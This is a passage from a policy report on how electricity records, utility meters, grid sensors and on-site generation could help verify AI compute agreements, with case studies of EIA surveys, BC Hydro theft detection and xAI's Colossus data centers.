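This total covers May 2024 to April 2025 and equals about 1.8% of US electricity consumption. Coefficients between 0.48 and 0.70 give a range of 68 to 99 TWh. Without meter readings from the sites, the team based its central value on engineering models of power flow inside a data center and checked that value against modeled PUE figures.

The 82 TWh is consistent with Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh, which also includes smaller data centers and large ones missing from the Harvard-led team's sample. By comparing its total with the IEA's figures, the team estimated that its sample covered 56–82% of hyperscale consumption.

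The method estimates total consumption better than it estimates a single site's. It applies the same coefficient to every site, so two 40 MW data centers are each estimated to use 203 GWh a year, even if one is full and the other has just opened. A site's estimate therefore adds no information beyond its capacity. Outsiders cannot easily check the capacities either, because the team's data agreement prevents it from publishing site names and coordinates. The list can still help a verifier find large sites, and a foreign government could probably buy something similar.

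### The 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners

EIA has tried once before to make large computing sites report their electricity use. On January 24, 2024, it asked the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which must approve federal surveys, for emergency permission to survey 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. Like AI data centers, their sites draw large amounts of power around the clock. The companies were to report every month on each facility they owned or operated. EIA estimated that the form would take half an hour to complete.

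EIA's request, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), gave two main reasons for haste. Bitcoin's price had risen about 50% in three months, which encourages more mining, and a cold snap was straining the grid. The agency estimated that mining used as much as 2.2% of US electricity, but conceded that it could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm". OMB approved the survey in two days. On February 9, EIA's *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2024) proposed continuing it for three years.

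The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry association, and Riot Platforms, a Bitcoin mining company, sued on February 22. They argued that EIA had not met the legal conditions for skipping public comment. According to Baker McKenzie's *To end a lawsuit, Department of Energy agrees to halt its survey* (2024), they also used the cold snap as an argument against the agency, saying that miners are among the first customers to cut their demand in such weather. Utility Dive reported another objection, that EIA sought proprietary data in some of the questions.

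The next day, a federal court in Texas ordered EIA to stop requiring answers from the plaintiffs and their members, and to lock away any answers it had already received. EIA withdrew the emergency survey on February 26, just over a month after requesting it. In the parties' *Notice of Agreement* (2024), the agency promised to destroy the data and allow 60 days for public comment before any new survey of miners. The government paid $2,199.45 toward the plaintiffs' legal costs.

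The court never decided whether EIA may compel companies to report their electricity use. Under the agreement, EIA could try again through the normal procedure, and the miners could challenge whatever it did next. The agency's legal position may be fairly strong. ARI traces EIA's powers to the energy crisis of the 1970s, when Congress created a predecessor to gather information from firms that consume energy as well as those that produce it. Some members of Congress have still wanted EIA's authority to be more explicit. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* describes a 2025 Senate bill, the Clean Cloud Act, that would authorize EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency to collect annual consumption data from data centers and miners.

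For a verifier, the speed of the collapse matters more than the legal argument. A company that objected to reporting under an AI agreement could also go to court, and a temporary order might leave the other side without data for weeks or months. Before the first deadline, a state that promised such reports would be wise to pass a law that clearly requires them.

### The proposed Form EIA-872

EIA moved more slowly with data centers. In March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies, one each for Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies that ran data centers in those areas and asked each to report on at least one data center. In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had called for a compulsory annual survey, EIA (2026) said that a second round would cover at least three more states. The agency planned to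 finish both rounds by the end of September and then develop a mandatory survey.

The notice of November 27 proposes a Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, for every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and to spend a total of 12,200 hours on the forms, or almost nine hours each. The survey would begin in 2027 and cover the previous year. The public can comment until January 26, 2027.

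The 1 MW threshold would include sites with roughly a thousand H100-class chips. It refers to design capacity, so a site would have to file even if most of its racks were empty. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a summary by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 of an article from the legal website JD Supra, reports that the definition covers separate buildings, clearly marked parts of buildings, and campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. A company with four 0.8 MW halls that share power and cooling on one campus would have to report them, but four such halls in different towns would each fall below the threshold.

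The notice says the form would cover energy consumption and related physical and operational characteristics, but it does not list the questions. The pilots are the best guide to those questions. EIA's letter to Warren mentions pilot questions on annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, floor area, year of construction, PUE, servers and cooling. Each pilot site received only some of them.

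The figure an operator reports will depend on whether the form asks for electricity *consumed* or *purchased*. The data center in the earlier example averages 70 MW and gets 30 MW of it from its own gas turbines. Its operator should report 613 GWh for the year if the form asks for electricity consumed, but 350 GWh if it asks for electricity purchased. EIA included on-site generation in the pilots, so the final form will probably ask about it, but the notice does not confirm this.

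The notice also does not specify whether companies must reply. EIA's letter referred to a mandatory survey. A voluntary one would be far less useful to a verifier, since an operator with something to hide could decline.

EIA would publish the answers only as totals, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. The law also bars the agency from using individual answers for anything but statistics unless the respondent agrees, and an employee who knowingly discloses them can go to prison. Checking a company's compliance with a treaty is not a statistical purpose, so under current law EIA could not pass its file on one data center to a foreign inspectorate, or even to an American agency that enforced the treaty, without the respondent's consent.

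### Reports from utilities and grid operators

A data center's utility could also report its consumption. The utility has its own meter readings and less reason than the operator to understate them, since it earns money on each megawatt-hour. According to *商傳媒*'s summary, Congress passed the Bipartisan Affordability and Jobs Act on December 1, 2026, a bill that would have EIA change Form EIA-861 so that utilities' regular reports include computing sites. The summary is secondhand and omits any mention of the president's signature, so the bill's status in early December is best treated as unconfirmed.

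If the change takes effect, its value to outsiders will depend on how much detail EIA publishes. The agency already releases Form EIA-861 sales figures for individual utilities. If it also published each utility's sales for computing, the figure for a rural utility serving a single data center would in effect be that site's annual purchases. In Northern Virginia, where one utility can serve dozens of data centers, the total would reveal little about any of them. Neither figure would include electricity generated on site.

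According to the same summary, FERC has approved a proposal requiring utilities, including those in PJM's territory, to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load registry. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported that PJM had proposed a registry in July, in a plan that would also let it cut power to large users during shortages. In October, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan for such cuts, so the registry may be a part it approved. FERC's approval of the registry also needs confirmation from a firsthand source.

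A registry of this kind would mainly help PJM identify and locate its large customers. It would be an excellent starting list for an inspectorate, because utilities would compile it from their own accounts and a developer could not stay off it by using a shell company. But it would only list customers above 50 MW, without recording how much electricity each one uses.

Reliability rules would add technical data. When the voltage on a line dips, a data center's protective equipment may switch the whole site to batteries within a fraction of a second. If several large sites do this at once, the grid suddenly has too much generation. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, sent utilities an alert in September 2025 with recommendations on studying, connecting and operating large loads. Such an alert can require utilities to report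 back to NERC, but not to follow the recommendations.

Binding standards may come next. In July, FERC set a fast timetable for addressing the risks data centers pose to grid reliability (Marshall and Tamborrino, 2026, *FERC sets speedy timeline to address data centers’ risks to grid reliability*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW supplied at more than 100 kilovolts, according to 商傳媒. Both were still proposals in early December.

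MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, has proposed a definition that could be more useful for verification. It would class a load above 50 MW as "computational" if at least 25 MW of the demand came from IT equipment (Howland 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). This label would separate data centers from other heavy users in MISO's records, but someone would have to tell MISO how much of each site's demand is IT power.

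### The European Union's rule

The EU has gone further than the United States in making individual sites report. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a more detailed regulation from March 2024, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power must send data to a European database, either directly or through a national system. That threshold is half the one EIA has proposed. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due every May.

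Operators report each site's total energy use and the energy used by its IT equipment, among other figures. The European Commission can then calculate the site's PUE, which is the ratio of the first figure to the second. A verifier with access to these figures would not have to guess the site's overhead.

The public sees much less, because the database publishes only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU as a whole. The regulation requires the Commission and national governments to keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The directive also requires operators to publish information about their sites, but it exempts trade secrets and other confidential information. An operator that regards its power use as commercially sensitive can rely on that exemption.

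Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection do not have to report. This exemption may be reasonable in a law about energy efficiency, but it would be a serious gap in an AI agreement, since a rival state would worry about military computing in particular.

### Could a foreign verifier see one site's metered use?

None of these schemes would reliably show a foreign verifier how much power a particular data center used, and the reason differs for each.

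| Scheme | Smallest site covered | Who reports | What a foreign verifier could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form EIA-872 (proposed) | 1 MW of IT design capacity | Data center operator | Statistical totals only |
| Amended Form EIA-861 (unconfirmed) | Not yet clear | Utility | Perhaps one site's purchases, where a utility serves only one |
| Large-load registry (unconfirmed) | 50 MW | Utility | Probably nothing, and the registry need not contain metered use |
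| NERC standards (proposed) | 50 MW, above 100 kilovolts | To be settled in the final standards | Probably nothing |
| EU database | 500 kilowatts of IT power | Data center operator | Totals and averages by country |

A published total can reveal how much electricity a single site uses if it covers very few sites. Guidi and colleagues' sample has only two hyperscale sites in Wyoming, which together use an estimated 1.2 TWh a year. If EIA published a measured total for those two, either owner could subtract its own consumption and learn the other's. To prevent this, statistical agencies normally withhold a figure when so few respondents contribute to it.

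An agreement could give inspectors the reports without requiring EIA to break its confidentiality rules. Operators keep copies of what they file, and each state could require its companies to give those copies to the inspectorate. China, which has its own compulsory monitoring of large energy users, could do the same. Inspectors could then treat the reports as declarations and compare them with other records.

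For the data center with gas turbines, the operator would declare 613 GWh of consumption and the utility would report sales of 350 GWh. The turbines should account for the other 263 GWh, and power plants of any size also have to report their output. If the three figures did not add up, inspectors would know which site to visit. Agreement among them would be reassuring only to the extent that the utility was independent of the operator, because the operator would have supplied the other two figures.

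Annual figures also hide changes in power use within the year, and they arrive late. A site that used 613 GWh could have averaged 70 MW all year or run at 100 MW for about 256 days and then shut down. A report for 2027 would not arrive until 2028, by which time a developer could have trained and released several models. Monthly reports, like those EIA wanted from cryptocurrency miners, would show a long shutdown but not a week of unusually high use.

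Compulsory reporting also depends on knowing which companies to ask. EIA had to identify the companies in its pilot areas before it could send them a questionnaire, and the owner of a secret data center would not come forward. A host state could search its utilities' accounts for customers that drew a steady load above 1 MW and had filed no report, but it would have to rule out many ordinary businesses and would miss any site that generated all its own power.

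## What grid operators measure and what outsiders can see

Electricity generation must match demand at every moment, so grid operators have to know within seconds how much power is flowing. They and the utilities therefore measure power continuously, from whole regions down to single customers. Readings taken close to a customer give the most information about that site's power use, but the public can rarely see them.

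### Regional demand

The most openly available data cover whole regions. EIA collects hourly figures from 65 balancing authorities, which match supply and demand in their own areas, according to the federal announcement *Hourly Electric Grid Monitor reports new information on U.S. electricity demand*. EIA's public website adds each hour's demand during the following hour (EIA, 2020). Figures for parts of the largest areas follow one to two days later.

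Nobody measures a region's demand directly. Catalyst Cooperative's *EIA Form 930*, a guide to the data, describes how a balancing authority calculates it from the metered output of power plants and the metered flows to and from its neighbors:

demand = net generation − net exports

If the plants in an area produce 62,000 MWh in an hour and 2,000 MWh flow out, demand in the area was 60,000 MWh. An AI data center drawing a steady 300 MW would use 300 MWh in that hour, or 0.5% of demand. The demand figure also includes energy lost in the lines, and losses of 2% would come to 1,200 MWh, four times the data center's use.

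Ordinary variation in demand also hides the site's draw. According to EIA, temperature, time of day and day of the week influence demand most. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices, PJM reported evening peaks about 5% below what it expected. In our example area, a 5% drop would be 3,000 MW, ten times the site's draw. A new data center that filled up over several months would be much harder to pick out than that drop.

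The raw figures also contain errors. In an example from Catalyst Cooperative, one balancing authority reports receiving 100 MWh from a neighbor that reports sending 50. EIA doesn't split hourly demand between homes, businesses and factories, and it leaves out demand that a customer's own generators serve directly.

The same site would be easy to notice in a small area. If demand there averaged 1,000 MW before the data center opened, an extra 300 MW would raise it by 30%. In a large area, data centers are noticeable mainly when many of them change their draw at once. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes two events in one Northern Virginia corridor in which protective equipment at many sites reacted together and cut demand on the grid by gigawatts. Those events revealed the combined size of the cluster, but a regional total could not show how much each building contributed.

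### Lines, substations and meters

A 300 MW site would normally connect to the transmission network through its own substation. The meter there measures how much power the site draws from the grid, apart from small losses. Even if the substation also served a town drawing 60 MW, the data center would make up 83% of the load.

| Level | Time between readings | Accuracy | Who holds the readings | What the public can see |
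|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region | One hour | Uneven, with gaps and errors in the raw data | Balancing authority, EIA | Hourly totals |
| Transmission line | Often a few seconds | 0.1–0.5% for billing meters between regional grids | Grid operator, line owner | Little, apart from commercial estimates |
| Substation and feeder | Usually a few seconds | About 6–18 kW for a typical feeder relay | Utility | Normally nothing |
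| Customer's meter | 15 minutes to an hour | 0.1–0.5% for revenue meters | Utility, customer | Normally nothing |

Most of the accuracy figures come from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a Canary Institute study. A feeder is a line that carries power from a local substation to nearby customers. The relay at its head cuts the power during a fault and also measures the flow. The United States has roughly 200,000 feeders.

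The customer's meter is the most specific source, but its readings are among the least frequent. It samples voltage and current thousands of times a second, multiplies them and adds the result to a running total of energy. At the end of each interval, it stores only the energy used. A reading of 10 kWh over 15 minutes therefore gives an average power of 40 kW but doesn't show changes within those 15 minutes. About 85% of US commercial meters are now smart meters that can record at such intervals.

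At a very large site, a small percentage error can be a lot of power. If the meter of our 300 MW data center is accurate to 0.2%, its reading could be off by 600 kW, and the transformers that feed the meter add their own error. The reading could closely match the site's declared draw and still miss the power used by a few hundred chips.

Security rules keep much of the detail from the public. Under a 2015 law, FERC can designate engineering information about the power system as critical energy/electric infrastructure information (CEII) if it could help someone plan an attack, which exempts it from release under freedom-of-information laws. Anyone who wants to see it must give FERC their identity and a reason, and normally must sign a nondisclosure agreement. The protected files include the network models that transmission companies submit every year, which contain the load planners expect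 at individual substations but not the load the substations actually carried.

Even when CEII rules do not cover a meter reading, utilities treat a customer's consumption as confidential business information. A foreign government would be unlikely to get either kind of data through an ordinary request. An agreement would have to create a separate right of access, and each side would worry that the data could help the other attack its grid.

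### Sensors outside the fence

Electricity traders have partly gotten around these restrictions by using sensors on land near power lines. The alternating current in a line produces a magnetic field that gets stronger as the current rises, and a sensor can measure this field without touching the line.

Staats, in *Apparatus and method for monitoring power and current flow*, a patent assigned to the data company Genscape, explains the method. The sensor sits within about 60 meters of the line and can be outside the strip of land that the utility controls. It compares the timing of the magnetic field with a reference signal, such as the line's electric field, to find the direction of the flow. A computer then works out the current from the field strength and the arrangement of the wires. Because a line runs at a nearly constant voltage, the current is enough to estimate the power:

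P = √3 × V × I × power factor

V is the voltage between two of the line's three conductors, and I is the current in each conductor. The power factor is 1 when voltage and current rise and fall together. If two 345-kilovolt lines supply our data center equally, each carries 150 MW, or about 250 amperes at a power factor of 1. With a sensor on every line into the site, an analyst can add up the flows to get the site's net draw from the grid.

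By 2013, Genscape was selling real-time data on more than 1,500 extra-high-voltage US lines, according to Power Systems Design's *Genscape Transmission RT service offers real-time transmission, congestion & flow data* (2013). Yes Energy now offers a similar service. Its *Live Power* advertises readings every 60 seconds in seven North American grid regions and lists hyperscale data centers among the sites it can track. Bennitt (2025), in *From Data Centers to Crypto Facilities*, wrote that the company monitored about 70% of the facilities its customers had asked for.

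Yes Energy, which sells the data, says it is generally within 10% of a validated control set, and within 1% at some sites. At our data center, a 10% error would be 30 MW, enough to power about 30,000 H100-equivalents at Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio, and a 1% error would be enough for about 3,000. The sensors could therefore show that a large site was running, and when it expanded or shut down, but they are a poor substitute for a revenue meter when an agreement sets a tight limit.

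A foreign government might be able to buy such data for American sites, but it could hardly send its own staff to install sensors beside a rival's power lines without permission. Under an agreement, sensors outside the fence could be a reasonable compromise, because inspectors could check a declared load without entering the building or connecting anything to the grid. The sensors would help only where inspectors already knew which lines to watch.

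### How small a site can a utility find?

Finding undeclared sites is much harder, particularly if a developer spreads one training run over many of them. Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the largest AI data centers use too much power to hide, but that sites below a regulator's monitoring threshold could not be detected by electrical or thermal means. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

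Parshall tested the electrical part of Rahman's claim. The study bases the size of its smallest site on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which would let owners keep clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents without registering them. It assumes that the searchers have reliable grid and meter data, and it does not cover off-grid power.

Parshall estimates that a 16-chip site draws about 26 kW at the meter. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips is rated at 10.2 kW, or 1.28 kW per chip. Real jobs run at about 80% of that rating, so 16 chips and the rest of their servers use around 16 kW. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%, which gives a range of about 21 to 34 kW, and Parshall assumes 60% for the central estimate. Newer Nvidia hardware with the same computing performance would lower that estimate to 15–18 kW.

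An average American home uses about 1.2 kW, so a 26 kW site would stand out on a residential meter. It would be less unusual as a business customer. Parshall estimates from a federal survey that 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW.

The load factor narrows the search. Most businesses use far less power at night, which gives them a typical load factor of about 0.5. A site that trains AI models around the clock would have a load factor close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share applied to all 943,000 buildings, a utility search would flag about 7,000 of them.

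That number is only a rough guide. The sample consists mostly of university and public buildings, and these buildings use at least twice as much power as a 16-chip site. It may include too few cold stores, telephone exchanges and other businesses that run all night. A simulated national building stock contained almost no buildings with such a steady load, but Parshall considers its load profiles too uneven. Even several times 7,000 addresses could feasibly be checked over a few years, so Parshall's conclusion that a small site with its own meter is easy to find seems sound, as long as somebody has the authority to search the data.

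Some utilities already search their accounts in this way. Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of homes with unusually high consumption, which they used to look for cannabis growers. According to court filings, the utility's threshold fell to 2,800 kWh a month, an average of 3.8 kW. A 16-chip site would use nearly seven times as much. The practice led to a lawsuit, and a national search for AI chips could face similar challenges. Parshall notes that US law gives businesses less protection from searches than homes, and that administrative warrants are possible.

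Readings from higher up the grid are less reliable for this purpose. A typical feeder splits its load across three wires, called phases, and a 26 kW load is about 1% of the peak on one of them. It is only 0.1% of the flow on a 115-kilovolt line. Parshall used recordings from the California Institute of Technology's campus to check whether such a load switching on could be detected at a meter carrying about 1 MW. At night, the jump was seven to eight times the typical background variation, but during the day ordinary equipment caused larger jumps, of 30–53 kW.

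An energy balance made a 26 kW jump easier to detect. After Parshall subtracted the readings of the downstream building meters, the jump was five to seven times as large as the remaining variation, even during the day, but only 1.1 to 1.3 times as large as the biggest jump that normally occurred once a day. The campus meters also took a reading every second, while most utilities have only 15-minute or hourly readings from their customers.

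False alarms would be a serious problem in a national system. If a detector produced one a day on each of the 200,000 feeders, utilities would have to handle about six million a month. For now, average load and load factor at the customer's meter are more practical signals than sudden changes on a feeder.

### Loads behind a larger customer's meter

A search of customer accounts works less well if the chips share a meter with a much larger customer, because their power use is then part of that customer's bill and the total may look normal. Parshall concludes that inspectors would have to visit a sample of such customers, and calculates how many visits they would need.

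The calculation assumes that a utility would notice any hidden load larger than a fifth of the host site's average load. A 16-chip site would need a host that draws around 130 kW on average, and Parshall estimates that about 235,000 US sites are large enough. A 2,048-chip site, which draws 3.3 MW, would have fewer than a thousand possible hosts. A site of about 20,000 chips would draw 32 MW, and only around fifty industrial sites use enough power to hide it. They include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, whose operations are well documented.

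Inspectors do not have to find every hidden site, because finding one would expose the violation. Parshall gives the number of random inspections as:

k = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of hidden sites, g is the desired chance of finding at least one of them, and d is the chance that a visit to the right place succeeds. For example, Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, would need 131 sites of 16 chips running for two years. With 235,000 hosts, a 95% goal and visits that always succeed, the formula gives about 5,300 inspections, or 2,650 a year.

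Parshall's inspection counts per year, under the same assumptions, are:

| Size of training run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites | Size of sites unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 24,112 | 8,239 | 329 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,649 | 1,627 | 329 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 267 | 181 | 77 | 804 |

Larger runs are easier to detect because they need more chips, and therefore more sites or bigger ones. Parshall compares the counts with the roughly 30,000 workplace inspections the Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out each year. All but one of the counts are lower.

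The smallest runs are the main weakness. For comparison, Rahman lists Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft treaty that supplied the 16-chip threshold would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the smallest run in the table. A run of that size would need only one or two 16-chip sites, so by Parshall's formula inspectors would need more than 90,000 visits a year, three times OSHA's total. The problem would grow as better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year.

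Two of Parshall's other assumptions are also optimistic. The first is that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right place. If half of those visits failed, most of the inspection counts would double. The second is that utilities catch every load larger than a fifth of the host's. Parshall tested a very simple search that flagged any customer whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. It missed 17–26% of the loads it should have caught, which would roughly double the inspections again. Together, these changes would raise the count for a 10²⁶ FLOP run on 16-chip sites from 2,649 to about 10,000, which would still be feasible. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, the count would exceed 90,000.

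A better search could reduce these numbers, since the one Parshall tested looked only at monthly energy use. Inspectors could also follow tips, and a credible tip would be far more useful than a random visit. Server repairers, electricians, internet providers and building staff might notice an unusual installation. Rahman recommends whistleblowing and forensic accounting alongside chip tracking.

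A 95% chance of detection may or may not deter a violation. In the model that Parshall uses, a rational developer cheats only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 95% chance of being caught would be just enough to deter a developer that valued a successful run at 19 times the penalty. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might value such a run even more. Detection could also come late in the two-year period, after much of the training was done.

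### Stolen power in British Columbia

The Canadian utility BC Hydro has searched a whole province for hidden loads of about this size. According to its figures, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s, an average of 97 MW, or about 1.6% of its sales. Parshall estimates from police records that there were 3,000 to 4,800 sites with 20–32 kW of lighting each. If cooling and ventilation used as much power as a US model suggests, there would have been roughly 1,200 to 1,700 sites.

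A provincial regulation required BC Hydro to build a system that could estimate how much power was reaching unknown, unmetered loads, and where. The utility first planned to install 30,000 new meters on its transformers and feeders, but decided that about 9,000 measurement points would be enough, most of them devices already on the grid. By December 2015 it had 9,116 points, or about six for each feeder, and a feeder served about 1,300 customers on average.

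The system used customers' smart meters to run an energy balance on parts of each feeder. Analysts ranked the unexplained gaps, and investigators then searched the area with portable equipment to find the connection.

BC Hydro says its smart-meter program cut theft by more than 80%. The feeder balance can explain only part of that drop, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the utility didn't begin adding feeder devices to its detection system until October 2014. It was already using smart meters and analyzing individual transformers by then. Parshall says that AI wrote the appendix containing this history. The appendix draws on BC Hydro's own filings, however, and supports a more modest claim than the main paper, which gives the energy balance a larger role.

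Even after this success, a lot of stolen power went undetected. An 80% cut from 850 GWh leaves 170 GWh a year, or about 19 MW on average. Parshall's 131 sites for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would draw 3.4 MW in total, so the remaining theft in one province could have powered more than five such networks.

An energy balance finds only electricity that no meter has recorded. If an AI site pays for its power, its consumption appears on both sides of the calculation and leaves no gap. BC Hydro's experience is therefore good evidence that utilities can find stolen power at this scale, but an inspectorate would need other methods to find sites that pay. The utility also had a strong financial reason to search, since the theft cost about 100 million Canadian dollars a year, and it would have no such reason to investigate a business that paid its bills.

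### Tracking chips instead

Scher and Thiergart, who prefer tracking chips to searching for hidden data centers, think even a 6 MW site with 5,000 H100 chips is too small to find by its power use. They add that the task is getting harder, because the computing chips deliver per watt has been growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year.

They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate. When they wrote in 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power used by data centers. Inspectors who visited every medium-sized data center would spend most of their time at sites without AI chips, including sites that run secret government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so inspectors could register the chips before they are sold.

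This seems to contradict Parshall, who finds that even 26 kW can stand out. The main difference is access to data. Parshall imagines a private developer hiding from a government that can search every utility account in the country, so the grid's records can be very useful. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government hiding chips from a rival that may never see those records.

A registry of new chips would miss the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate are untraced. The 131 sites in Parshall's example would need about 2,100 chips, or 0.2% of that number. A good estimate of how many chips are missing would help inspectors decide how many customers to visit. Scher and Thiergart favor monitoring both chips and data centers.

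An agreement between rival states could use Parshall's inspection counts only if both sides could trust the data behind them. This would be especially difficult in China, where the state-owned State Grid runs most of the network. Without independent readings, inspectors could not rule out customers whose records looked normal, so there would be more possible hosts than the 235,000 in Parshall's calculation.

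Parshall's counts also cover only sites that draw power from the grid, and the study leaves off-grid sites to future research. An industrial plant with its own generators might sell less power to the grid so that it can run extra computers, and this change would leave evidence in its production and fuel records.

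## On-site power generation and the evidence it leaves

A utility's meter records only a site's net import. The example data center uses 70 MW and makes 30 MW with its own turbines, so the meter shows 40 MW. If the turbines made 90 MW, the site would export 20 MW and look like a small power plant. Many meters log imports and exports separately, but neither figure includes the power that the site makes and uses itself. Evidence of that power has to come from the generators, their fuel and their exhaust.

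### Four kinds of on-site supply

Most data centers have backup generators, usually diesel, which run during grid failures and regular tests. Suppose the example site that uses 613 GWh a year has 130 MW of these generators and runs them at full output for 50 hours a year. They would produce 6.5 GWh, or about 1% of the site's consumption, so the utility's meter would still record almost all the power the site uses.

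Temporary turbines, which burn gas and often arrive on trailers, power a site until its grid connection is ready. The manufacturer GE Vernova says it can install one of its 35 MW units in 14 days, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, an analysis by Thomas, who heads Cleanview, a company that tracks data centers and power projects.

Other developers build permanent plants and also connect the site to the grid. At Stargate Abilene, an OpenAI data center in Texas, the developer Crusoe completed ten turbines with a combined 360 MW in January 2026. Crusoe can keep them as backup once the grid connection is large and reliable enough. The utility's meter would then record nearly all of the site's power use.

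Some sites have no grid connection, so there is no utility meter to read. Two 200 MW gas plants under construction for Meta in New Albany, Ohio, are examples. A site can also connect later. Meta's 366 MW plant in El Paso, Texas, is due to operate without a grid connection for its first five years and may then join the local utility's network.

### Planned and operating capacity

Thomas counted 59 US data centers that plan to generate their own power, with a combined capacity of about 90 GW. That is more than a quarter of all the data center capacity planned in the country. Very little of the 90 GW was running in mid-2026.

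| Status in mid-2026 | Projects | Generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53,291 MW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32,476 MW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1,094 MW |
| Operating | 4 | 1,990 MW |

Cleanview compiled the list from permits, company filings and press releases, and used satellite images to check whether construction had started. The total is volatile, and the earlier edition of *Bypassing the Grid* listed 46 sites and 56 GW. Enverus, an energy research company, expects on-site generation to serve 22.5 GW of new data center demand from 2026 to 2030, a quarter of Cleanview's current figure. Cleanview's figure is higher partly because it counts the capacity of every announced generator, including spares, but most of the gap probably comes from projects that Enverus does not expect by 2030. Thomas also doubts the schedules and estimates 5 to 13 GW for the end of 2027.

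If the 1,990 MW of on-site capacity in operation ran at full output for a year, it would generate 17.4 TWh, or 9% of Berkeley Lab's estimate for all US data centers in 2024. Utility meters therefore still record most of the electricity that US data centers use, but they may record none of it at some of the largest sites. Three-quarters of the operating on-site capacity belongs to xAI.

### Colossus 1: turbines before the grid

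xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*, the grid could supply only 8 MW when the site opened in July, and 50 MW after the city's utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), upgraded a substation that summer. The article cites an estimate that the site's 100,000 chips would need 155 MW. With all of them running on a 50 MW supply, the utility's meter would have missed at least two-thirds of the site's draw.

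In November 2024, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplies MLGW, approved 150 MW for the site. E&E News' *TVA backs Elon Musk plan to power ‘world’s largest supercomputer’* reported that gas turbines were already carrying part of the load. Two months later, MLGW was still arranging a new substation to deliver the approved power and was reviewing a request for another 150 MW, according to Fortune (2025). Although accurate, the connection file described a supply that the site did not yet have.

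Outsiders learned about the turbines mainly by looking at them. *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents local opponents of the project, gives a timeline. In August 2024, SELC asked the county health department for any permits at the site, and there were none. In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. SELC's aerial photographs from April 9 showed 35.

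The mayor of Memphis then said that only 15 were running. On April 24, SELC flew back with a thermal camera and found more than 30 in operation. The camera can show which turbines are on because a running gas turbine releases exhaust at several hundred degrees, while an idle one is close to air temperature. SELC is a party to the dispute, but anyone with an aircraft could have repeated the flight. A thermal image is weaker evidence of how much power each turbine is producing, because the exhaust is also very hot at half output.

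The county approved the 15 turbines in July 2025, and xAI removed the ones without permits. By May 2026, the site had about 500 MW of supply, with 300 MW from the grid and roughly 198 MW from 12 remaining turbines, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. Cleanview inferred the second 150 MW of grid power from satellite images of what looked like a finished substation. A verifier reading MLGW's meter would now see most of the power Colossus 1 uses, which was not the case in 2024.

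### Colossus 2: a gigawatt without a utility

The power use of Colossus 2, which has more than a million H100-equivalents, is much harder to measure from grid records. The data center is in Memphis, but its turbines are just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former power plant site that xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought in July 2025. Private lines carry the power to the data center. Cleanview reported that, as of May 2026, Colossus 2 took no power from a utility. MLGW had studied options for supplying between 260 MW and 1.1 GW, but xAI had not made a final request.

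Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would need no air permits because they sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months, so there is no permit file recording their arrival. Much of what the public knows about them comes from lawsuit exhibits, which Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, compiled in a critical letter to Musk (Pallone, 2026).

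On August 18, 2025, a consultant for xAI told the regulator that the company planned to have 16 temporary turbines. Eleven days later, 18 were on the site in Mississippi. SELC dates the first public sign of them to November, when neighbors complained about the noise. However, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes commercially available satellite images from September 8 that already show several turbines in place.

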